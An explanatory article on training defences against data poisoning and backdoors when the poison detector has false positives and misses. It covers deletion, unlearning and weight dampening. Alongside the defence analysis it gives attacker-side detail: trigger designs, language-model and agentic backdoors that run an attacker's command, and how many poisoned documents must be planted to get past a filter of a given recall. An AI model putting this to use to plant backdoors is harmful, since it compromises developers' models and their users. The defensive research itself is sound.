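# Training against backdoors when the poison detector makes errors

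## Backdoors, detectors and the two kinds of error

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in its input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a patch of pixels or almost anything else that a model can learn to recognise. An attacker can install a backdoor by planting or altering some training examples, called poisoned examples, so that the trigger always appears together with the behaviour the attacker wants. The model then learns that pairing along with everything else in the data. A developer who suspects poison can run a detector, which is any procedure that flags training examples as probably poisoned. Detectors miss some poisoned examples and flag some clean ones, and the developer usually can't tell which flags are wrong. Some training procedures therefore treat the flags as uncertain evidence and try to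 produce a clean model anyway.

### How poisoned examples install a backdoor

The standard image case comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They copied some of the training images from a set of handwritten digits and lit up a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They changed the labels of the copies, so that a marked 1 might carry the label 5, and trained an ordinary network on the originals and copies together. With the single-pixel trigger, they tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on the original images, while at least 99.9% of marked images received the attacker's label. When stop signs carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, a network trained the same way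 read more than 90% of them as speed-limit signs.

Some filters in the first layer of the digit networks responded specifically to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the street-sign networks, but they did find groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the sticker was present. Ordinary test images never activate these filters or neurons, so testing on clean data does not reveal them.

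It helps to write down what training does with such data. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, split the training loss into a part from the clean examples $D_c$ and a part from the poisoned examples $D_b$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}[\ell(f(x),y)] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_b}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer $f(x)$ is from the label $y$. Standard training reduces both terms, and the second is usually easier to reduce because the poisoned examples share a feature that predicts their label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks. In all nine, loss on the poisoned examples fell much faster than loss on the clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. Many detectors look for traces like this.

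Language models have no class labels to falsify, so the attacker instead chooses the text that follows the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built documents that begin with normal text, continue with a trigger string and end in random gibberish. Models trained on a corpus containing these documents wrote normally until the trigger appeared and produced gibberish after it. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Triggers and responses can also be less conspicuous. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used ordinary-looking file paths to make a model run an attacker's command, and capability tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

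The digit attack is a *dirty-label* attack, since the attacker changes the label as well as the input. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker perturbs only the input and the label stays correct, so a human checker has very little to notice. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which 48 professional annotators inspected the products of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poison.

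### Who controls what

A threat model states what each side can do and what it knows. In the one that matters here, the attacker controls some of the training data and nothing else. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, describe this attacker as a malicious data provider, who can inject examples but cannot touch the training procedure or the finished model. (Gu and colleagues assumed someone stronger, a dishonest contractor who does the training. Changing how one trains is no help against that.)

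The defender has full control of training but does not know the trigger, the target behaviour or the number of poisoned examples. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li and colleagues) and *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) both make this assumption. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) stress in *TraceGuard* that the defender may not even know whether there is any poison. This matters because a detector can flag examples even when all the data is clean.

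Two numbers describe the trained model. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. *Clean accuracy* is its performance on inputs without the trigger. A defender wants the first low and the second high, and a low attack success rate alone proves little, since a model that no longer works on any input can have one too. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of published defences on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs, and all but one either left the attack working or drove clean accuracy close to zero. Yet fewer than half of the 183 defence papers it reviewed reported clean accuracy.

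Anyone with clean test data can estimate clean accuracy, but measuring attack success requires the trigger. A real defender does not have the trigger, while researchers do because they planted it.

### The confusion table

Suppose a training set has 100,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 80% of the poisoned examples but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
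|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags (800 of 1,000, or 80%). Some papers call it the true positive rate. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean examples that the detector flags (4,950 of 99,000, or 5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned (800 of 5,750, or about 14%). The *missed poison* is the 200 poisoned examples that the detector doesn't flag.

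So six flags in seven are wrong, although the detector sounds decent. The reason is that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1, and a small fraction of a very large group is still a lot of examples. With $\pi$ for the poisoned share of the data, $r$ for recall and $q$ for the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1%, with recall still at 80%, would raise it to about 45%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about detecting break-ins on computer networks: when attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits the detector. Precision also falls as poison becomes rarer. With 100 poisoned examples instead of 1,000, it would be below 2% at the original error rates.

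The rates in the table are not especially pessimistic. Lin and colleagues tested three existing detectors on digit images in which the largest class was twice the size of the smallest. Recall was 62%, 88% and 99%, with false positive rates of 10%, 38% and 18% respectively. TraceGuard, a newer filter for paired images and text, does much better, averaging 98.4% recall and a 5.4% false positive rate over 19 attack set-ups. But when its developers cut the poison in one of those attacks to under 5% of the data, recall was zero at all four levels they tried.

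Moving the detector's threshold does not eliminate both kinds of error. One kind of detector flags examples with unusually low training loss. Li and colleagues note in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that some poisoned examples keep a high loss. Many clean examples also reach a low loss if training runs long enough. Because the two groups overlap, no fixed threshold separates them exactly, a difficulty that *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also describes. A stricter threshold flags fewer clean examples but misses more poison, and a looser one does the reverse.

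### What each error costs

A poisoned example that the detector misses stays in the training data and still helps implant the backdoor. Even a detector with high recall can therefore miss enough poison for the attack to work. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, about 250 documents were enough to backdoor a language model, regardless of the amount of clean text around them. TraceGuard's filter caught about 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but deleting only the caught examples lowered the attack success rate from 81% to 79%, while deleting all of the poison lowered it to under 2%. These figures come from one training run per condition, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

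Missed poison does further damage if the defender treats the unflagged data as certified clean. Several defences need a small trusted set to compare everything else against. According to Han and colleagues, *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) showed that five such defences failed with less than 1% of the trusted set poisoned, and that for one of them a single bad image in 100 was enough. Only 0.2% of the unflagged examples in the table are poisoned, but a random draw of 100 has about a 19% chance of including at least one poisoned example, and a draw of 1,000 about an 88% chance.

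A false alarm takes a clean example out of normal use. Losing a random 5% of a large dataset would probably do little harm, but false alarms are not random. The TraceGuard team ran their filter on a poison-free mixture with equal numbers of examples from each source. It flagged 6% of the examples from one source and 41% from another. Deleting the flagged examples would have changed the make-up of the data as well as its size. Losing clean data may also help the attacker. In the ToxicTextCLIP tests, deleting randomly chosen clean examples and none of the poison raised the attack success rate from 81% to 94%. That is again a single run, and the same control *lowered* the success rate of another attack, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

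The harm an error does also depends on how the trainer uses the detector's flag. Deleting a clean example by mistake loses only that example, but training the model to do the opposite of what the example teaches could make the model worse.

### Where "noise-aware" comes from

Backdoor research has no single established name for training that is built around an unreliable detector. "Noise-aware training" is a fair description, and the adjective comes from weak supervision, the practice of training a model on labels known to be unreliable. (In speech recognition the same phrase means something unrelated: *Environmental Noise Embeddings for Robust Speech Recognition* (2016) uses it for feeding a network an estimate of the background noise.)

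Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, wanted to train classifiers without labelling data by hand. Their users wrote *labelling functions*, short rules that vote +1 or −1 on an example or abstain. If the task is to decide whether a sentence describes a gene as the cause of a disease, one rule might look the pair up in a database, while another applies a rough heuristic that covers many more sentences less accurately. The rules have different error rates and contradict each other. The method first estimates how accurate each rule is from the pattern of votes across the whole dataset, with no true labels to check against. It then trains the classifier on an average over both possible labels, weighting each by its probability given the votes. Ratner and colleagues called this average the *noise-aware empirical risk*. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, it is

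$$L(w) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\;\sum_{y\in\{-1,1\}} P(y \mid \lambda(x))\;\ell(w;x,y)$$

where $S$ is the dataset, $\lambda(x)$ stands for the votes on example $x$, and $w$ for the classifier's weights. If the votes all but settle the label, this is ordinary training. If they leave it at fifty-fifty, the two terms pull against each other and the example pushes the classifier toward neither answer.

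The same idea applies to backdoors if the uncertain label is whether someone poisoned the picture, rather than its class. The detector's flag is a noisy version of that label. In the confusion table, a flag raises the probability of poison from 1% to 14%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.2%. Noise-aware training here means any training that treats the flags as evidence of roughly that strength and is designed to work even though some of them are wrong.

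Data programming fits this problem imperfectly because it learns error rates by comparing several rules. With only one rule, the accuracy term cancels out of the equations, so we can estimate from a single detector's flags how often it fires but not how often it is right. The guarantees that Ratner and colleagues prove also assume that, given the votes, nothing else about an example carries information about its true label. That assumption may be tolerable for rules that err by accident, but an attacker who designs examples to evade the detector has a strong incentive to violate it.

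### What a trainer can do with a flag

The simplest option is to remove the flagged examples and train on the rest. Unlearning uses the flagged examples as a sample of what the model should stop doing, and trains or edits the model to undo what they taught it. Reweighting keeps every example but gives less weight to those more likely to be poisoned. The trainer can also keep the flagged input, including the trigger, and replace the output, so that the model sees the trigger without the attacker's response. Another approach confines what the flagged examples teach to a chosen set of parameters, which the trainer deletes before deployment. Or the trainer can add a prompt to the flagged examples that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, and leave it out at deployment, in the hope that the model will only behave badly when asked.

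## Removing flagged examples and what the missed ones still do

Deleting the flagged examples and training on the rest is the baseline for every other method. A noise-aware method is worth its extra complexity only if, given the same flags, it results in a lower attack success rate than deletion and loses no more clean accuracy. How well deletion works depends on how much poison the detector misses and how much is needed to implant the backdoor.

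### How much poison image detectors find

Lin and colleagues ran twelve published detectors and their own, RPP, against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Before filtering, every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The table shows results for four of the detectors on a balanced dataset, where all classes are the same size. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate.

| Detector | What it flags | BadNets | ISSBA | Sleeper Agent | Narcissus |
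|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | outliers in the model's internal features | 93.1% / 5.6% | 45.5% / 4.2% | 61.3% / 5.1% | 12.1% / 8.5% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | unusually low training loss | 86.4% / 3.9% | 52.8% / 3.5% | 20.3% / 1.7% | 1.8% / 2.8% |
| TED | an unusual path through the model's layers | 100.0% / 2.9% | 93.6% / 12.5% | 90.3% / 11.4% | 91.7% / 10.5% |
| RPP | predictions that barely move under noise | 98.5% / 5.9% | 94.6% / 7.7% | 95.0% / 16.2% | 96.1% / 19.6% |

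Unlike BadNets, ISSBA hides a different, nearly invisible trigger in each image. Sleeper Agent and Narcissus are clean-label attacks, meaning their poisoned examples keep their correct labels. Spectral signatures, a standard detection method since 2018, catch 93.1% of BadNets poison but only 12.1% of Narcissus poison. STRIP, another well-known detector, catches 98.5% of BadNets poison but none of the Narcissus poison. Narcissus is probably harder to detect because correctly labeled examples stand out less.

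RPP and TED do much better. RPP's recall ranges from 89.0% to 98.8% across all ten attacks, but with a false-alarm rate of 19.6%, it would mistakenly flag nearly 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

RPP starts by training a preliminary model on the suspect data, so that this model learns the backdoor. It then adds random noise $\epsilon$ to each image and measures how far the predicted class probabilities $p(x)$ move:

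$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert p(x) - p(x+\epsilon)\rVert_\infty$$

The norm is the largest change in any one class's probability, and three noisy copies of each image are enough to estimate the average. Attackers design triggers to work reliably, so a trigger tends to keep the prediction stable under noise, which makes $\Delta P$ small. RPP uses 100 images known to be clean to set its threshold so that about 5% of them fall below it.

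RPP's certificate is meant to guarantee that RPP flags any poisoned image whose trigger exceeds a size computed from the noise level and the model's predictions, provided that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's class. The measured recall is a better guide than this guarantee, because the published proof appears to prove the converse, that any flagged image must have a large trigger. The certificate also limits the probability of flagging a clean image to at most about 6%, but the measured false positive rate was above 6% for most of the ten attacks. That may be because the preliminary model has already trained on the clean images being inspected but not on the 100 reference images, so the two groups are not comparable in the way the proof requires.

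Detectors also miss more poison when classes are imbalanced. When Lin and colleagues made the largest class 200 times the size of the smallest, RPP's recall fell to between 42% and 83%, and spectral signatures caught at most 15% of the poison in any attack. The same imbalance made backdoors easier to install. On handwritten digits, 18 poisoned images (0.3% of the data) gave an attack success rate above 95%.

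### Filters for language-model fine-tuning

The best recent figures for language models are higher. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, filter fine-tuning data by looking at each example's gradient, which is the change to the model's weights that training on that example alone would push for. They take the gradient for the output layer and compute its 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly it points in each of 16 independent directions. After scaling these values to sum to one, they compute the entropy

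$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j, \qquad k = 16$$

The score is 0 if the whole gradient points in one direction and 1 if it spreads evenly. Poisoned examples score higher. The proposed explanation is that the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from a poisoned example, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions.

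They tested the filter on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four attacks, poisoning 10% of the data. In all 16 combinations, recall was 100% and the attack success rate after training was zero. Recall also stayed at 100% when they varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%. Precision was worse on one dataset, WebQA, where the reported scores imply that 42% to 46% of the flagged examples were clean. Even with those examples removed, accuracy on WebQA stayed within two percentage points of training without a filter.

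*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder setting, in which several organisations train a shared model without showing each other their data. Each organisation clusters its own examples by their gradients, and a server compares the cluster centres so that an organisation with little data, or mostly poisoned data, can use information from the others. The method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success almost to zero.

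The two papers also contain some of the most direct evidence on missed poison, because both test an older filter, GraCeFul, on WebQA with 10% poison. In one test, GraCeFul runs on the whole dataset. In the other, ten organisations each run it on a tenth of the data, and it does much worse. The recall figures are consistent with a total of about 340 poisoned examples, so we can estimate how many were missed.

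| Training | Attack | Recall | Missed poison (approx.) | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, Llama | four attacks | 89–90% | 35–39 | 50–99% | 0% |
| Ten organisations, Vicuna | AddSent | 79% | 71 | 91% | 22% |
| Ten organisations, Vicuna | BadNets | 66% | 116 | 96% | 40% |
| Ten organisations, Llama | BadNets | 49% | 174 | 100% | 86% |
| Ten organisations, Llama | AddSent | 47% | 179 | 99% | 92% |

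Removing half of the poison did very little, while removing nine tenths worked as well as removing all of it. This is what one would expect if the backdoor needs some minimum number of poisoned examples, but the model, attack and training setup also change from row to row, so the results don't form a clean dose-response curve.

Recall figures from different papers are not interchangeable, even when they share a name. The ProtegoFed figures are averages over ten organisations, which can hide a complete failure at one of them. GraCeFul, for example, missed all of the poison at one organisation and raised many false alarms at another. In one set of tests, Lin and colleagues use "recall" to mean the share of poisoned images that RPP's certificate covers. Spectral signatures flag a fixed number of examples, 1.5 times the expected amount of poison, so their recall depends on an estimate that a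 real defender might get badly wrong. Recall measured at 10% poison also may not hold at 0.1%.

### How much an attacker has to plant

Souly and colleagues measured the minimum number of poisoned documents needed to implant their gibberish backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each standard run used about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They measured the backdoor's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text.

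With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so extra clean text did not weaken it. Some kinds of clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

This makes it easy to work out what a filter costs the attacker. If the attacker plants $m$ poisoned examples and the detector has recall $R$, then $m(1-R)$ of them stay in the training data. A backdoor that needs $n$ examples survives if $m(1-R) \ge n$, so the attacker has to plant

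$$m = \frac{n}{1-R}$$

With $n = 250$, and the average document length that Souly and colleagues report, the numbers are:

| Recall | Documents to plant | Share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.0016% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.016% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.16% |

With a filter that has 99.9% recall, an attacker must insert a thousand times as many poisoned examples to get the same number through. This is a real obstacle, but the attack may still be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a representative pretraining corpus, which is more than the attack in the last row of the table requires.

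The formula assumes that the detector misses poisoned examples at random. An attacker who learns what kind of example the detector overlooks can plant only that kind, and may need little more than $n$. The formula also treats recall as fixed, but some detectors, including TraceGuard, can find a smaller share of the poison when there is less of it, so planting less could work better against them. The smallest number that worked was 250, but the true minimum is somewhere between 100 and 250, so the figures in the table could be up to 2.5 times too high.

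By the same formula, filtering helps the defender much more in fine-tuning, where datasets are small. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Against a filter with 99% recall, the attacker would need 5,000 to 9,000 poisoned examples, which is at least half of a dataset of 10,000. In web-scale pretraining, a hundred times as much poison would still be a tiny share of the data.

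The change from a working backdoor to a failed one can be fairly abrupt. In another experiment, the same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$\text{attack success} = 0.86\,N^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker plants 100 examples in a dataset of 10,000. The curve gives a success rate of 86% both without a filter and with one that removes half of the poison at random. At 80% recall the rate is 55%, at 90% it is 11%, and at 95% it is about 1%. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact values mean little. Still, the flat stretch at low recall resembles the GraCeFul results.

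The number needed, $n$, also depends on how the model is trained. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, it rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest setting, so a defender cannot look up a single value of $n$ that applies to every training run.

### A backdoor that needed more than 250 documents

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to implant. Hu and colleagues tried to implant something more useful to an attacker, a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. The most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, such as a commit message or a manual page, which stated that the trigger calls for the command but never showed a model obeying it.

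The developer's side of the experiment was clean. After pretraining, each model went through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, none of it poisoned. The researchers then drew 32 responses to each triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one response contained the command. Their reasoning is that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. It's a defensible measure, but it gives much higher numbers than counting single responses. These are the results after all three stages, averaged over three training runs:

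| Trigger | Model size | At least one of 32 responses | Single response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string of characters | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Later clean training had almost no effect on the strongest of these backdoors, so a defender can't count on it to remove backdoors caused by poisoned examples that a filter misses. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 responses was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates after the same three stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

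(There is evidence on the other side. When Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English, attack success fell to nearly zero in one model and below 30% in another. But that training targeted the attacker's behaviour directly, and a real defender wouldn't know what to target.)

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters against such attacks need "near-perfect recall", but their own tests with less poison make this less clear. In all five runs with 250 documents, across the three model sizes, the success rate after post-training was zero. With the rare string, cutting the poison from about 500,000 documents to 50,000, as a filter with 90% recall and random misses would, lowered success over 32 responses from 20.0% to 0.8% in the largest model. With 2,500 documents, equivalent to 99.5% recall, the rate was 1.4%, which is low but perhaps not low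 enough for an agent that runs commands on people's computers.

These lower-dose results come from single training runs, and they don't all agree. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 documents in a smaller corpus reached 20.8%, compared with 0.8% for the larger model. The biggest gap in the evidence is for the file-path trigger, the dangerous one. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it failed with 250 documents and nearly always worked with about 500,000, and the researchers tested nothing in between. The number of documents it needs could be anywhere in that range, and the recall a filter needs against it is just as uncertain.

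### When deletion is enough

Deletion works when the number of missed examples is well below the number the backdoor needs. This is most likely when the attacker planted few examples, the detector has high recall for that attack, and the behaviour takes many examples to learn. A detector with only 60% recall would stop an attacker who planted 250 gibberish documents without expecting a filter, because 100 documents would remain and 100 were not enough to install the backdoor. For small fine-tuning sets, a filter as good as GradSentry could well be enough defence against the attacks it has been tested against so far.

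A defender facing a new attack usually doesn't know how many examples were planted, how many the backdoor needs, or what the detector's recall is. Removing only some of the poison may also achieve nothing. In experiments on unlearning, retraining without the identified poison brought no improvement when recall was below 80%. Deleting the flagged examples also discards what are often the defender's only samples of the backdoor.

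## Unlearning a backdoor from a small set of known poison

Unlearning uses the flagged examples instead of discarding them. The poisoned examples in an attack usually share a trigger and a target behaviour, so a few of them may be enough to identify what to remove, even if many others are still in the data. Deletion therefore needs a detector with high recall, but unlearning mainly needs one with high precision, because a clean example in the flagged set makes the model unlearn something it should know.

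Only one in seven of the examples flagged by the detector in the confusion table was poisoned. A defender who planned to unlearn the backdoor would set a much stricter threshold. If that left 100 flagged examples, nearly all of them poisoned, recall would be only 10%, but the flags could be far more useful for unlearning.

### Isolating 1% of the data and training against it

An early method of this kind is Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Li and colleagues published in 2021. It builds on their finding that training loss falls faster on poisoned examples, and its first step is to keep the clean ones from catching up. For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, they minimise

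$$L_{\text{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell(f(x),y)-\gamma)\cdot \ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

While an example's loss is above $\gamma$, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once the loss drops below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Li and colleagues call this *local gradient ascent*. The loss on clean examples ends up hovering around the threshold. The formula treats poisoned examples the same way, but their loss doesn't hover there because, according to the paper, it falls too fast for the threshold to hold it.

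Local gradient ascent worked against BadNets, the simplest attack. With 10% of the data poisoned, Li and colleagues isolated the 1% of examples with the lowest loss after 20 passes. Local gradient ascent raised precision, the share of isolated examples that were poisoned, from 26% with ordinary training to 100% on CIFAR-10, and from 21% to 100% on a subset of ImageNet.

The second step lowers the loss on the unflagged examples $\hat D_c$ and raises it on the isolated ones $\hat D_b$:

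$$L_{\text{GGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_c}[\ell(f(x),y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat D_b}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The minus sign makes the model worse at giving the isolated images the attacker's label. The formula doesn't limit how large the second loss can grow, so this step has to be gentle. Li and colleagues first trained normally on all the data for 60 passes to recover clean accuracy, then used the second loss for the last 20 passes at one thousandth of the initial learning rate. The model therefore has plenty of time to learn the backdoor before unlearning starts.

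With 10% poison, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 poisoned training images. The isolated 1% is only 500 images, so recall is at most 10%, and at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the set that the trainer treats as clean. The next table shows attack success after unlearning, with 1% of the data isolated in every case. The Trojan attack uses a watermark as its trigger, Blend mixes a pattern into the whole image, and Dynamic generates a different trigger for each image.

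| Poisoned share | Highest possible recall | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 8.6% | 13.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

Without the defence, all four attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time at poison levels up to 50%. Across ten attacks with 10% poison, the defence cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% without lowering clean accuracy.

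Unlearning the 500 flagged images was far more effective than deleting them. When Li and colleagues removed those images, 1% of the data in the BadNets case, and retrained from scratch, attack success stayed at 100%. They also tried nine other treatments, such as shuffling the labels of the isolated images or adding noise to them, and attack success never fell below 99.9%. When they isolated 20% of the data instead, retraining without it reduced attack success to 11%.

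All of this depends on the isolated set containing poison, and against later attacks it may not. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the low-loss detector flagged a smaller share of Narcissus poison than of clean images. The flagged set therefore contained a lower proportion of poison than the data as a whole, and unlearning it would mostly damage the model. Li and colleagues recognised that an attacker might keep the loss on poisoned examples high, but they knew of no way to do it without controlling the training. With Narcissus, the attacker apparently needs to control only the data.

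### Varying the share of poison that the defender knows

Anti-Backdoor Learning tests low recall only indirectly, by adding poison while keeping the isolated set the same size. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues varied recall directly in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). They trained image classifiers on partly manipulated data, then gave five unlearning methods a random sample of the manipulated images, ranging from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The sample contained only manipulated images, so precision was always 100%. Real detectors don't necessarily find a random sample.

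They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue labeled for the presence of cancer. To create the backdoor, they whitened a patch covering 0.3% of the pixels in the bottom right corner of an image and changed its label to class zero. In the main experiments they did this to 1% of the training data, which is 500 images in each CIFAR dataset. On the CIFAR datasets they also tested *interclass confusion*, swapping the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. This is label noise because it has no trigger, but it is a useful contrast to the backdoor.

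Their main measure is *corrected accuracy*, the share of triggered test images to which the model gives the true label. High corrected accuracy is harder to achieve than a low attack success rate. For example, if a model stops reading a marked stop sign as a speed limit but reads it as a yield sign instead, the attack success rate falls without corrected accuracy rising.

| Method | What the trainer does | Removes the backdoor with 10% of the poison known? | Change in clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 |
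|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Deletes the known poison and starts again | No | +0.8 / +0.2 points |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | Deletes the known poison and trains the existing model further | No | +1.0 / +0.4 |
| Bad Teacher | Trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the known poison | No | +0.3 / 0.0 |
| Scrub | Trains away from the model's old answers on the known poison and towards them on the rest | Only on PCam | +0.7 / +0.1 |
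| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Shrinks the weights that matter unusually much to the known poison | Yes | −8.9 / −3.3 |

Retraining had no effect on the backdoor when the defender knew less than 80% of the poison. Even at 80%, the 100 poisoned images left among 50,000 were enough to keep the backdoor working. In the confusion test, by contrast, retraining helped a little more with each additional batch of known images. This suggests that a long range without improvement is typical of backdoors, but not of wrong labels in general. Goel and colleagues found similar trends with 0.2% and 2% of the data poisoned.

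Catastrophic Forgetting and Scrub fail for much the same reason as retraining, since they too keep training on the remaining data, including the missed poison. Bad Teacher also does this, and it pushes the model towards random answers on triggered images, when the aim is correct answers.

Scrub failed on the CIFAR datasets even though, like Anti-Backdoor Learning, it uses gradient ascent on known poison. The difference may have several causes. Li and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the model stopped giving triggered images the attacker's label, whereas Goel and colleagues required the true label. This would explain why Scrub did well on PCam even with little of the poison known, since PCam has only two labels and moving away from the wrong one leads to the right one. Goel and colleagues also used Scrub's forgetting step only in the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, so the model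 could relearn the backdoor from the missed poison in the remaining 800. Anti-Backdoor Learning continues the ascent until training ends. It also had 500 isolated images, while Scrub had 50 at the 10% level. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters most.

### Shrinking the weights that serve the poison

The one method that worked with little known poison involves no further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, designed it for privacy, to make a model forget particular people's data on request. It first estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ is to a set of examples $S$, using the average squared gradient (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix):

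$$F_{S,i} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in S}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

A large value means that a small change in the weight would change the model's answers on those examples a lot. The trainer computes this once for the whole training set $D$ and once for the known poison $D_f$, and then edits each weight:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min\!\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{F_{D,i}}{F_{D_f,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } F_{D_f,i} > \alpha F_{D,i} \\[2mm] \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

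The threshold $\alpha$ sets how specialised to the poison a weight must be before the trainer shrinks it, and $\lambda$ sets how much it shrinks. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 20 times as important to the poison as to the whole dataset shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while one that is five times as important does not change. Foster and colleagues considered a simpler rule that zeroes every weight with any importance to the unwanted examples, but that would ruin the model because most weights matter at least slightly to almost everything.

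The missed poison does little harm here. The model never trains on it again, so it can't restore the backdoor. It does enter the average over $D$ and makes the backdoor's weights look somewhat more useful than they are, but 450 missed images among 50,000 barely affect that average. By the same reasoning, the method ought to get worse as poison becomes a large share of the data, and Goel and colleagues never tested more than 2% poison.

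With 50 of the 500 poisoned images known, dampening restored accuracy on triggered images in under two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. But averaged over all the shares of known poison, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about nine percentage points, from 90.5%. The method is also very sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of threshold and strength each time and kept the best, judging by clean validation accuracy and by how many of the known poisoned images changed class. A real defender could choose settings the same way, but only a few of the settings that preserved the most clean accuracy removed the backdoor.

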